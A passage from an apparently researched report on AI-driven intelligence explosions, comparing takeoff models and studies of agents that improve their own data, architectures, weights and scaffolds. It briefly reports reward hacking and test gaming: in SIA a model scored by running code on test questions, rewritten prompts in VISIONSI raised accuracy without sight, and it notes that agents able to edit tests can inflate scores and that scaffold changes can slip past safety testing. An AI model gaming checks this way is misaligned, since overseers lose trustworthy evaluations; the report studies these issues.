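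| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 18 | The same owners, with indirect influence from chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All three | About 23, or 32 with all the sun's energy | The same owners, chip suppliers and much of heavy industry | United States and allies, China, the Gulf states and others |

An explosion in which chips also improve is still a software explosion if the software improvements would have been enough on their own. This makes the labels hard to apply while events are under way, since someone has to judge what would have happened if chips had not improved. It also explains why Davidson and colleagues expect an AI-technology explosion to be less sudden than a software explosion, even though adding a second feedback loop can only speed things up. By definition, an AI-technology explosion occurs only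 when software improvements alone are not enough.

If software progress stalls, an explosion could still come later. Better chips would leave room for new software designed to suit them, and more fabs would leave room for new chip technology. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at about 50% with software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with chip production added as well. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The case for chip production is the simplest, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough raw materials.

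They define accelerating progress as each jump in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, taking less time than the one before. OscarD objected that this does not specify how many jumps have to get faster. Automation could speed up one jump and then stall, and physical limits will eventually end any acceleration. He preferred to track when the transition starts, how sudden it is, and when and at what level progress plateaus.

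The type of explosion affects who gains power because each loop needs the cooperation of different people. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States. A company there could run a software explosion on chips it already has, and if the explosion were large enough, one company or country might pull far ahead. Once progress depends on better chips, AI companies need the cooperation of firms in Taiwan or the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion also requires mines, construction and power stations, which favours countries that can expand their industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues suspect that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this.

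This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the explosions may come one after another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a software explosion adds at least six orders of magnitude within months and then shortens the delays in the two chip loops. A company with that large a lead might be able to dictate terms to its suppliers, and the later stages would then spread power less than the table suggests.

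### Data, energy, data centres and robots

Classifying data as software works well for synthetic data, which an AI company can generate on its own computers, but less well for data that requires physical experiments. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining experimental data would involve one of the longest delays in the software loop, and that such data could be a separate category. They doubt that experimental data drives much of current progress.

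Energy has no loop of its own. Forethought uses the energy supply to set the limit on chip production, so an AI that helps build solar farms would probably count under chip production, although it makes no chips. The definitions of the loops do not mention data centres either. Building more of them fits best under chip production, because chips need somewhere to run, but an AI that schedules jobs more efficiently in an existing data centre has improved software. The LessWrong commenter who raised the point about ASML thought a full-stack explosion might look more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy, and that energy would have to grow at some point. An author agreed and said the paper had not explained this well.

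Chip production also includes robots and the work of designing them. This is a little inconsistent, since designing a better chip counts as chip technology.

One item on Yudkowsky's list, an AI earning money to rent more servers, is hard to classify. The AI gains computing power, but the world has no more chips, and no better ones. This counts as a channel in a claim about a single company, but across the AI field as a whole it only moves chips from one user to another, unless the extra demand leads someone to build more.

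Of the three categories, software groups together the most dissimilar changes. A new scaffold can be in use the same day without changing the model's weights, whereas a new architecture usually requires training another model, and a good dataset can improve several models in turn. Some of the quick changes have large effects. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that selected post-training enhancements were each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

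Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and suggest ways to divide each one further. One software category is usually enough for predicting who would hold power, because the same company tends to control its models' data, architecture and scaffolds. But someone who knows only that AI has improved an AI company's software cannot tell whether any model has changed.

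## Reading the channels out of a takeoff model

The three feedback loops of Davidson and colleagues show where AI could speed up its own development. A takeoff model puts such loops into equations to forecast how much faster progress would become. Its variables amount to a classification of channels, because whoever writes the model has to decide which quantities to track separately and which to combine.

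A reader can find how a takeoff model classifies the channels by looking for each one in the equations. Training data, for example, may have a variable that AI's work can raise, or one that follows a fixed schedule regardless of AI's work. It may also share a variable with something else, such as algorithms, or be missing. The reader can use the model to study what happens when AI gets better at producing data only if data has a separate variable that responds to AI's work.

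### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model had separate variables for most of the broad inputs. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes how it worked. Davidson used a comparison with the human brain to estimate the computing power, or "compute", needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental work people can. He then divided research on software and chips into many tasks, which AI would take over gradually as effective compute grew.

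In Davidson's model, three things determined how much research got done: the share of tasks AI could do, the compute for running AI workers, and the compute for experiments. Research raised software efficiency, which was multiplied by training compute to give effective compute. More effective compute let AI take over more tasks. The model also included rising spending on compute, but it used a single number for software efficiency, so it couldn't distinguish a better dataset from a better architecture.

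With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's categories stayed the same despite this change, so a wrong forecast does not show that its categories were bad.

### The simple case, with chips held constant

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used far fewer variables in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted to know whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, so they held chips constant and, as in the software loop, counted nearly everything else as software, including data and scaffolds. They also assumed that AI already does all the research.

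They illustrate the feedback with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Four papers would take them two months, which keeps the pace steady.

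The parameter r measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency, S, doubles each time cumulative research effort, E, doubles.

1. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Eʳ.
2. To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. The chips stay the same and AI research labour is proportional to S, so each doubling begins with twice as much labour as the one before.
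4. The time needed is effort divided by labour, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Progress can still be fast while it slows down. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so if the first takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings make software about 30 times as efficient in less than a year.

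If r stayed above 1 forever, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Davidson and Houlden avoid this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. They also include compute for experiments, which they hold constant, and allow for researchers getting in each other's way when many work in parallel. Their factor is 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where r now measures returns to research labour alone and p is smaller when extra labour adds less. With p = 0.5 and r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, compared with 0.79 in the simple case. A smaller p makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually, but whether r is above or below 1 still determines which happens.

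### A change of category that changes the forecast

For example, if an AI company's software efficiency doubles three times while its cumulative research effort doubles twice, then r = 3/2 = 1.5, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If AI then takes over all the research and the first doubling takes eight months, the tenth will take one month.

Now suppose that one of the three past doublings came from training data the company bought from people, such as worked solutions written by doctors and engineers. An analyst who treats this data as a separate input attributes only two doublings to software research, so r = 2/2 = 1.0 and there is no acceleration. The tenth doubling takes eight months, just like the first. Both calculations use the same company history and differ only in how the analyst classifies the purchased data.

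AI may soon write equally good solutions itself, which would support the higher figure, but using that figure for this reason builds a prediction about AI's abilities into the forecast through the definition of software. Another analyst might keep all three doublings and count the doctors' and engineers' work as research effort, which would also lower r.

Real estimates of r are close enough to 1 for such choices to matter. Epoch's central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. But researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and try algorithms that only work at larger scales. Those gains are attributed to the researchers in the estimate of r. Eth and Davidson recognise this problem and lower their best guess to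 between about 0.5 and 2, assuming the chips stay the same.

### Chips and spending in GATE

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI gives chips and software an equation each. The equation for software efficiency is

(dS/dt) / S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is spending on software research, θ is how effective that spending is, λ determines how much extra spending helps, and φ determines whether progress gets harder (if positive) or easier (if negative) as software improves. Hardware efficiency, H, follows an equation of the same form with its own spending. A unit of effective compute costs 1/(H·S), so doubling either one halves the price. They take effect differently, though: better software helps every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only the chips people buy afterwards.

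AI affects these equations indirectly, by automating tasks across the whole economy. This raises output, and an imaginary planner invests some of it in chips and research. AI in GATE therefore helps fund research, whereas in Eth and Davidson's model it does the research itself. If a coding agent made every software researcher twice as productive at the same cost, a GATE user would have to raise θ by hand, because the model has no variable for this effect.

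80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses GATE as its example of a slower takeoff, in which chips and robots drive progress over five to 20 years, and *AI 2027* as its example of a fast one, in which algorithms matter most. The difference in speed comes partly from the choice of variables, since AI that speeds up research by enlarging the economy can't do so until the economy grows.

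GATE also classifies thinking time differently. A model often gives better answers if it computes for longer, and in one of GATE's examples, using 100 times as much compute for answering is equivalent to using ten times as much for training. GATE treats longer thinking as a way of using compute, while Davidson and Houlden list techniques for it under software. Both are reasonable, because longer thinking requires both a technique and the chips to run it. A claim that "the model improved because it now thinks for longer" could therefore go into either category.

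### Coding, taste and experiments

The AI Futures Model splits research labour into coding and "research taste", while the other models treat it as a single input. Coding determines how quickly a project can carry out experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Compute for experiments is a third input. Once AI has taken over the coding, additional coding helps less and less because the project runs short of compute for its experiments. In the model's fastest takeoffs, improvements in taste are enough to keep progress accelerating.

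Dividing labour in this way lets the model represent an AI that writes all the code but chooses poor experiments. With a single variable for labour, the model could only represent such an AI as a fairly good researcher. The distinction is useful because Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

The formula that combines the inputs can matter as much as the list of inputs. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling research labour always speeds up software progress by the same proportion, even if experiment compute stays constant. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with the same two categories of input, but with a ceiling on how much labour alone can speed up progress. If the ceiling is 100, more or cleverer AI researchers can make progress up to 100 times as fast as today, but any further speedup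 requires more compute.

In 2026, AI Futures Project updated its takeoff model to simulate the leading AI system's training run, because most new algorithms don't improve an AI system's abilities until someone trains one with them. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the takeoff model. There is still no variable for data, which implicitly improves in proportion to algorithms. Trends in chip supply are external inputs, and the takeoff model does not include AI's work on chip research.

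The forecasters then use judgement to correct for some of these omissions. Eli Lifland moves his dates later because data might run short, and speeds up the takeoff because AI could help design and make chips. His colleague Brendan accounts for chips by randomly capping the length of the takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped. So a channel missing from the equations can still affect the published forecast, and a reader has to check the adjustments as well.

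A model can also use fewer categories. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It includes neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste, yet its median forecast has AI doing more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. The extra detail may not be needed to estimate a rough date, but it is needed to tell whether coding or taste is holding AI back.

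Burtsev goes furthest in merging channels. His model has a single "recursive gain" for everything that stronger AI adds to later research, so an analyst could use it to compare the strength of two companies' feedback, but not to tell whether that feedback came from data or scaffolds. In the basic version of the model, more chips or spending speed up progress without changing whether that progress is self-reinforcing.

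The table shows where the four main models put each channel.

| Model | Has its own variable | Merged with something else | Held constant, set from outside or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Software research, chip research, spending on compute, experiment compute | All software gains, in one efficiency figure | Compute needed for AGI |
| Eth and Davidson | Software, research effort | Data, architecture, training methods and scaffolds in software; coding and taste in research effort | Chips, spending on chips |
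| *GATE* | Chip efficiency, software efficiency, spending on each and on more chips | All algorithmic gains in software efficiency; coding and taste in research spending | Data |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 version | Coding, research taste, experiment compute, the leading training run | Data, with algorithms | Growth in chips; AI's work on chips |

### What effective compute hides

All four models express software progress as a multiplier on computing power. This combines very different improvements into one total, but the total doesn't show where they came from. If effective compute has quadrupled, the cause could be four times as many chips, a training method that needs a quarter of the computation, or twice as many chips and a method that needs half the computation.

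Historical data cannot always separate the causes of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress and additional compute for the other half. They hold compute constant in their simulations, so "three years of AI progress" in one year means six years' worth of software progress. If software's true share were a third, it would mean nine years' worth.

Effective compute also depends on the test used to measure ability. Software has become twice as efficient if half the computation now produces a model with the same score on that test. A new training method could halve the computation needed to reach a given score in coding and save nothing in translation. AI Futures Project mentions this dependence in explaining why its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks, instead of effective compute. But within the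 takeoff model, the index is just effective compute rescaled so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so the switch does not separate any channels. The project also increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute can determine how capable a model is.

The figure can also blur the difference between training a model and running it. Eth and Davidson's AI researchers multiply because better software lets each one run on less compute, whereas Epoch's estimate for computer vision measures the fall in compute needed to train a model. For image recognition, OpenAI found that training and running efficiency improved at almost the same rate, doubling about every 15 or 16 months. That gives some support for using one in place of the other, but not every improvement affects both. For example, a faster program for feeding data into training runs does not make the finished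 model more efficient to run.

New abilities are the hardest gains to convert. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold a helpful conversation and giving it a convenient interface, and Eth and Davidson ask how to measure that kind of progress. They think new abilities matter much more than pure savings in computation. They propose that a new ability "doubles" software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This definition is sensible, but using it requires measuring cognitive output, which is harder than counting arithmetic operations.

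Some gains can't be expressed as saved computation. If an engineer adds a web search tool to a model's scaffold, the agent can answer questions about this morning's news. No amount of extra training last year would have given the old system that ability, because the news had not happened yet. Burtsev measures progress by the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks, with resource prices held constant, so his measure counts savings in any resource, not just computation. But if the old system could not do a task at any price, there is no earlier cost to compare with. A modeller then has to leave the gain out or guess what it is worth, and either choice changes the estimate of r.

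## Dividing software by the part that is changed

Adding web search to an agent is one of many ways to improve an AI system after its main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called these "post-training enhancements" and sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a web browser that the model learns to use
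- prompting, such as asking the model to think step by step
- scaffolding, meaning programs that direct the model or several copies of it
- solution choice, where the model generates many answers and something picks one
- data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning

They compared the types by "compute-equivalent gain", which they calculated as follows:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
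2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But, like effective compute, the gain depends heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

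The five types describe techniques, and one technique can change several parts of a system. Toolformer, for example, needed new weights as well as new tools. We can identify which part an improvement is in by asking what someone would have to copy to reproduce it elsewhere. That might be a dataset, a design, a training program, a file of weights, the scaffold's code or a larger computing budget.

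| Part | What an AI edits | Does the change reach the next model? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples, or a program that generates them | Yes, if the next model trains on them | Producing and checking examples |
| Architecture | The code that defines the network's layers | Only if the next model uses the new design | Training each candidate from scratch |
| Training algorithm | The goal of training, or the rule for adjusting weights | Yes, in every run that uses it | A training run for each serious test |
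| Weights | Nothing directly; it chooses examples and rewards | Only if the next model starts from these weights or learns from this model's output | Anything from brief fine-tuning to a full run |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools and code | Often, but it may suit the next model less well | Many trial runs, but no training |
| Computing time per answer | The number of attempts or the length of reasoning | The technique does, but the expense recurs | Extra computation for every answer |

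### Training data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which AI produces all the training data. It started with two networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs the programs, and the learner practises predicting their output one byte at a time.

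The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues rewarded output that would move the learner's weights along their recent path. Rewarding output that is hard for the learner to predict could have rewarded programs that emit random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

Neither network trained on any human text, yet with more compute the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music. Its error followed the curve L(C) = E + AC^(−α), where C is compute, E is the error the curve approaches as compute grows, and A and α are fitted numbers. The learner improved much more slowly when the programs came from a source that did not adapt to it. People still had some influence, because Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate.

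A dataset can still be useful after the model that wrote it has been replaced. But examples chosen to suit one learner's level may be too easy for its successor, and in that case the generator is more useful to keep than the dataset.

### Architecture

An AI can change an architecture in an afternoon by editing code, but it has to train a network with the new design to find out whether it is better. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave this work to 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary attention compares each new word with all the earlier ones, while linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of them, which takes less computation for long texts but can lose details.

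Each agent received a profile from a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Over 80 rounds, a scheduler picked agents to propose designs, favouring those with good results but also sometimes picking those it had tried less. Other agents reviewed each proposal and wrote the code. Designs that passed were trained from scratch at about 150 million weights, all with the same amount of compute, so a design that needed more compute per token trained on less text.

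The best design added a second, simpler memory to the one in the baseline. When Liu, An and colleagues scaled it up to 1.3 billion weights, it beat the baseline in every category of test. This is good evidence for the design at that size, though a design can lose its advantage in much larger models. GPT-6 Astra's own architecture stayed the same throughout. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that ran 1,773 experiments on the same kind of problem, and reports 105 successful designs.

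An agent that can edit a whole training file may change settings such as the learning rate as well as the architecture, so a better score need not come from the architecture. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a control in which a second agent runs the same search, with the same five minutes of training per experiment, but may change only the settings. Any advantage the unrestricted agent has over the second agent comes from the architecture.

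Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) also separated the two in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* and found that their gains came mainly from the architecture. Their language model found good designs quickly but soon stopped improving on them. A conventional search program then tried combinations of a design's components, and on one classification task it cut the error from 45% to 39%. In a case like this, the language model is responsible for only part of the gain.

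### Training algorithm

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) expect better training algorithms to contribute most to recursive self-improvement, because every later training run benefits. They contrast this with data, which is limited by the finite stock of human text, and with systems engineering, which speeds up the same computation until it reaches the limits of the hardware. The agent that sped up the program feeding data into training runs was doing systems engineering, because it made training faster without changing how the model learned.

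Chi and colleagues' benchmark consists of ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours and one advanced chip to improve the algorithm, and it can submit only code. The researchers then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a test the agent could not access. They run and score the original code the same way. A score of 0.1 matches the original, and 1.0 is the best result the test allows.

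The 290 attempts scored 0.166 on average, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The scores are low partly because of the scale, since a 1.0 on one task would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. But 124 attempts, more than two-fifths, scored below 0.1, which means they left the codebase no better than before, and usually worse.

A language model sorted the 263 submissions whose changes it could classify. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only the settings of the training run, such as its length or learning rate, and these scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learned and averaged 0.226. On one task, agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of perfect moves and got the maximum score. Stronger systems were more likely to change how the model learned, so some of the difference between the averages reflects the systems'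 ability.

Chi and colleagues describe data as separate from the algorithm, but when sorting the submissions they count new training data as a change to how the model learns. This inconsistency affected at most 21 submissions.

### Weights

An AI changes a model's weights indirectly, by supplying the examples or rewards for a training run. *SPADE* (2026) describes a 2025 system called Absolute Zero, in which one model writes coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check the answers.

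*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends this idea to longer tasks. One part of the system explores a simulated environment, composes multi-step tasks, and records checkpoints that a program can verify. An agent then trains on these tasks. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the agent scored 59.67 without human-written tasks. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.65, and the strongest rival method that also used none scored about 52.

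Like the faster training code, this case fits two categories, in this case data and weights. The difference matters when a company builds another model. In *Explorer-Zero*, agents that first trained on their own tasks also did better after further training on human tasks, so the gain survived into the next stage. A company that trains its next model from scratch would lose that gain unless it kept the tasks or taught the new model with the old one's output.

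### Scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's demand for proof with tests on coding benchmarks. They began with a deliberately simple agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents, and each of its 80 rounds works like this:

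1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working "children".
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then more if it does well.
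5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than the parent's.

This formula gives a value of 0.5 to an agent that solves half its tasks and has no children, and about 0.05 to a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has four working children, its value falls to 0.1. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, some of which lead to good designs much later.

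On SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent at the time. Some changes were simple, such as letting the agent replace a few lines instead of a whole file. Another change had the agent try a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt, so part of the gain may come from more computing time per answer.

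Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature changed. The figures for Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, come from a subset of the tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
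| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench without improving as an editor. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11, which are the points that bear on whether the process is recursive. Spending differed between the runs being compared. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

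The finished scaffold also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Polyglot and concluded that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result is very weak support, because the evolved scaffold raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A scaffold can carry over to the next model, but its benefit has to be measured again.

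*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) offers the explanation that a scaffold optimised around one model comes to depend on how that model plans and acts. Results in *JoMoHa* (2026) fit this. Two versions of a scaffold both scored 95.0% with an earlier version of the model, but with a later version, one scaffold stayed at 95.0% and the other reached 96.5%.

Scaffold changes can also raise a score without improving the ability people care about. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. An automatic method for rewriting the agents' instructions raised accuracy by 7.3 points, but 3.8 of those points remained when the researchers blurred the images. In one case, the new instructions gave "metal" as an example answer to questions about materials, and the agent kept answering "metal" when it could no longer see the object.

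Without an outside test, it can be unclear whether a rewritten scaffold is better. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions and decide when to stop. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once went on for 101 rounds.

### Changing scaffold and weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) argues that research on self-improving agents had split into two "silos". One group, which included the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrote scaffolds and left the weights alone. The other updated weights while an agent worked on a task, but used a fixed scaffold and a training procedure written by people. The SIA system can change both scaffold and weights. A "Feedback-Agent" reads the full record of each attempt, then either rewrites the scaffold or starts reinforcement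 learning, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

| Task | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right criminal charge (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a program for AI chips (score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Changing both parts beat changing only the scaffold on every task. Hebbar and colleagues did not report a version that changed only the weights, so their results cannot show that changing both beats changing the weights alone. A more serious problem is that, on the legal task, the model earned rewards during training by running its programs on the test questions, so the 70.1% result probably overstates how well it would do on new cases.

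Hebbar and colleagues also believe training gave the model knowledge no scaffold could supply. Their example from the gene-activity task is two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The scaffold-only version never produced these lines, but anyone could have added them to a scaffold.

Other work from 2026 provides the missing comparison between changing both the weights and the scaffold and changing only one. *WHALE* (2026) alternates between training a small model and searching for a better scaffold. On search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, it scored 4 to 24 points higher than changing only the weights, changing only the scaffold, or training the model while revising only its prompts. On mathematics, new scaffolds helped only after the weights had changed. In *JoMoHa*, changing only the weights reached 89.5%, only the scaffold 80.5%, and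 both 97.0%. The case for combining the two is therefore good, though it rests more on these experiments than on SIA.

### Computing time per answer

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long a model thinks. From the lowest level to the highest, the average score roughly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.204, while the typical cost of the agent's work on a task rose about 20-fold, from $1.69 to $34.60. The extra cost recurs each time someone uses the higher setting.

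Repeated revision usually brings smaller gains each time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gave Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults, with 1,650 runs in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stronger model's average score rose by 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. Some of this decline in gains is built into the measurement, because a solved task cannot improve further.

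Taking a majority vote among many agents did not solve the problem either. The 30 agents in this experiment came from one family of models and tended to fail on the same tasks, so the majority was wrong on 23 of the 55.

### Why frozen weights do not settle the question

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an agent whose weights never change must eventually stop improving. They do not accept that it must stop soon, as such results might suggest, or that its improvement must slow steadily until then.

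They start by supposing that the quality of an agent's work begins at V₀, cannot exceed a ceiling B, and rises by ηₜ in round t. The gains can add up to at most B − V₀, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. If quality starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 1, only 0.6 is left to gain. This limit does not determine when the gains will shrink. They can increase again if the agent becomes able to make changes it could not make before, for example because it has written a tool for testing parts of a program separately.

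The argument about frozen weights needs two further assumptions:

- A new scaffold can increase the range of changes that an agent is able to make, even though its weights stay the same.
- For any given weights, there is a maximum quality that no scaffold the model could build would exceed.

If both hold, an agent with frozen weights can speed up after levelling off, but it cannot pass the maximum unless someone changes its weights or architecture.

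The second assumption is easy to doubt because a scaffold can include a database, a conventional program or a connection to a stronger model. In those cases the maximum no longer depends only on the agent's own weights, so freezing them guarantees even less.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support for the first assumption, since its score rose by 30 points while its underlying model stayed the same. But it may have become more reliable at tasks that the original agent could already solve on some attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations, but have not run it. The experiment would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and record which tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. They also found that less code was changed as real AI-assisted programming sessions went on, but the decline was similar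 when people programmed without AI, so it does not show that AI agents have reached a limit.

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 20% on SWE-bench and the best one scored 50%, but both use exactly the same model, so someone who checked only the weights would find no change. Under their safety policies, AI companies test models in good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new tests after more training, so they can miss improvements to a scaffold between tests.

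An inspector therefore also needs a record of the scaffold's code, the tools it can call, and whether the agent can write new tools and keep them. Some changes to these will not matter, so monitoring them will raise false alarms. The most important permission to look for is the ability to edit tests, because an agent that has it can raise its score by making the tests easier.

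## How machine-learning surveys sort self-improving agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of hundreds of systems that researchers have described as self-improving, self-evolving or self-rewarding. Several surveys propose categories for these systems, and four of them are detailed enough to use on a new system. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by what changes, when, how and in which field of work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the weights or the scaffold changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) sorts by both what improves and how closely people check it. Liu and colleagues sort by both what improves and where the feedback comes from.

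### What counts as self-improvement

Surveys differ on whether a chatbot that corrects its own draft but retains nothing afterward counts as self-improving. Ren and colleagues exclude it because they count only changes to an agent's lasting configuration, and they regard the conversation so far as working state. Chen, Wang and Qu include it because their definition covers better outputs as well as better systems. Liu and colleagues treat it as the first stage of improvement, but add that saving the corrected draft does not make the agent better at its next task.

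Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or structure, based on its own experience or feedback, to do better in future. They set three conditions: the change must come from the agent's experience, it must last and affect behaviour, and the agent must start some of the exploration or learning itself. An agent that only corrects its current draft fails the second condition. Gao and colleagues still discuss Self-Refine, a well-known method of this kind, because they decided against a strict cut-off in such a young field and describe a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution". Applying their definition strictly therefore excludes some of their own examples.

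### The part that changes

Gao and colleagues write an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}). The system can contain several agents or steps, numbered i, each with a model ψᵢ, a context Cᵢ (its prompt and memory) and a set of tools Wᵢ. Γ is the architecture, which determines the order in which the agents or steps run and how they work together. A new attention mechanism inside the neural network would not count as a change to the architecture in this sense. An improvement produces a new system, Π′ = f(Π, τ, r), where τ is the record of what the agent did, r is the feedback, and f is the procedure that makes the change.

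Ren and colleagues divide an agent into only two main parts, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights, Σ for the scaffold and t for time. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They sort weight changes by the source of the training signal, which can be examples the model wrote, its own judgements, or its experience in an environment. Their main conclusion is that changing the weights is slow and expensive but gives stable gains across many tasks, while scaffold changes are faster and easier to undo. A system like WHALE, which alternates between weight and scaffold changes, falls under each category in turn.

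They also show why "the agent has learned a skill" is a poor description of an improvement. An agent can store the same skill as a tool, an instruction, a note in memory or a change to its weights, so the description doesn't identify which part changed.

Liu and colleagues add the agent's surroundings and write A = (M, H; E) for model, harness and environment, with the semicolon marking the environment as outside the agent. E includes the tasks the agent practises on, their difficulty and the rules of any simulation. Outputs and the improver can also change, which gives five possible targets.

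Chen, Wang and Qu sort 1,250 papers partly by component and partly by the stage at which the improvement happens:

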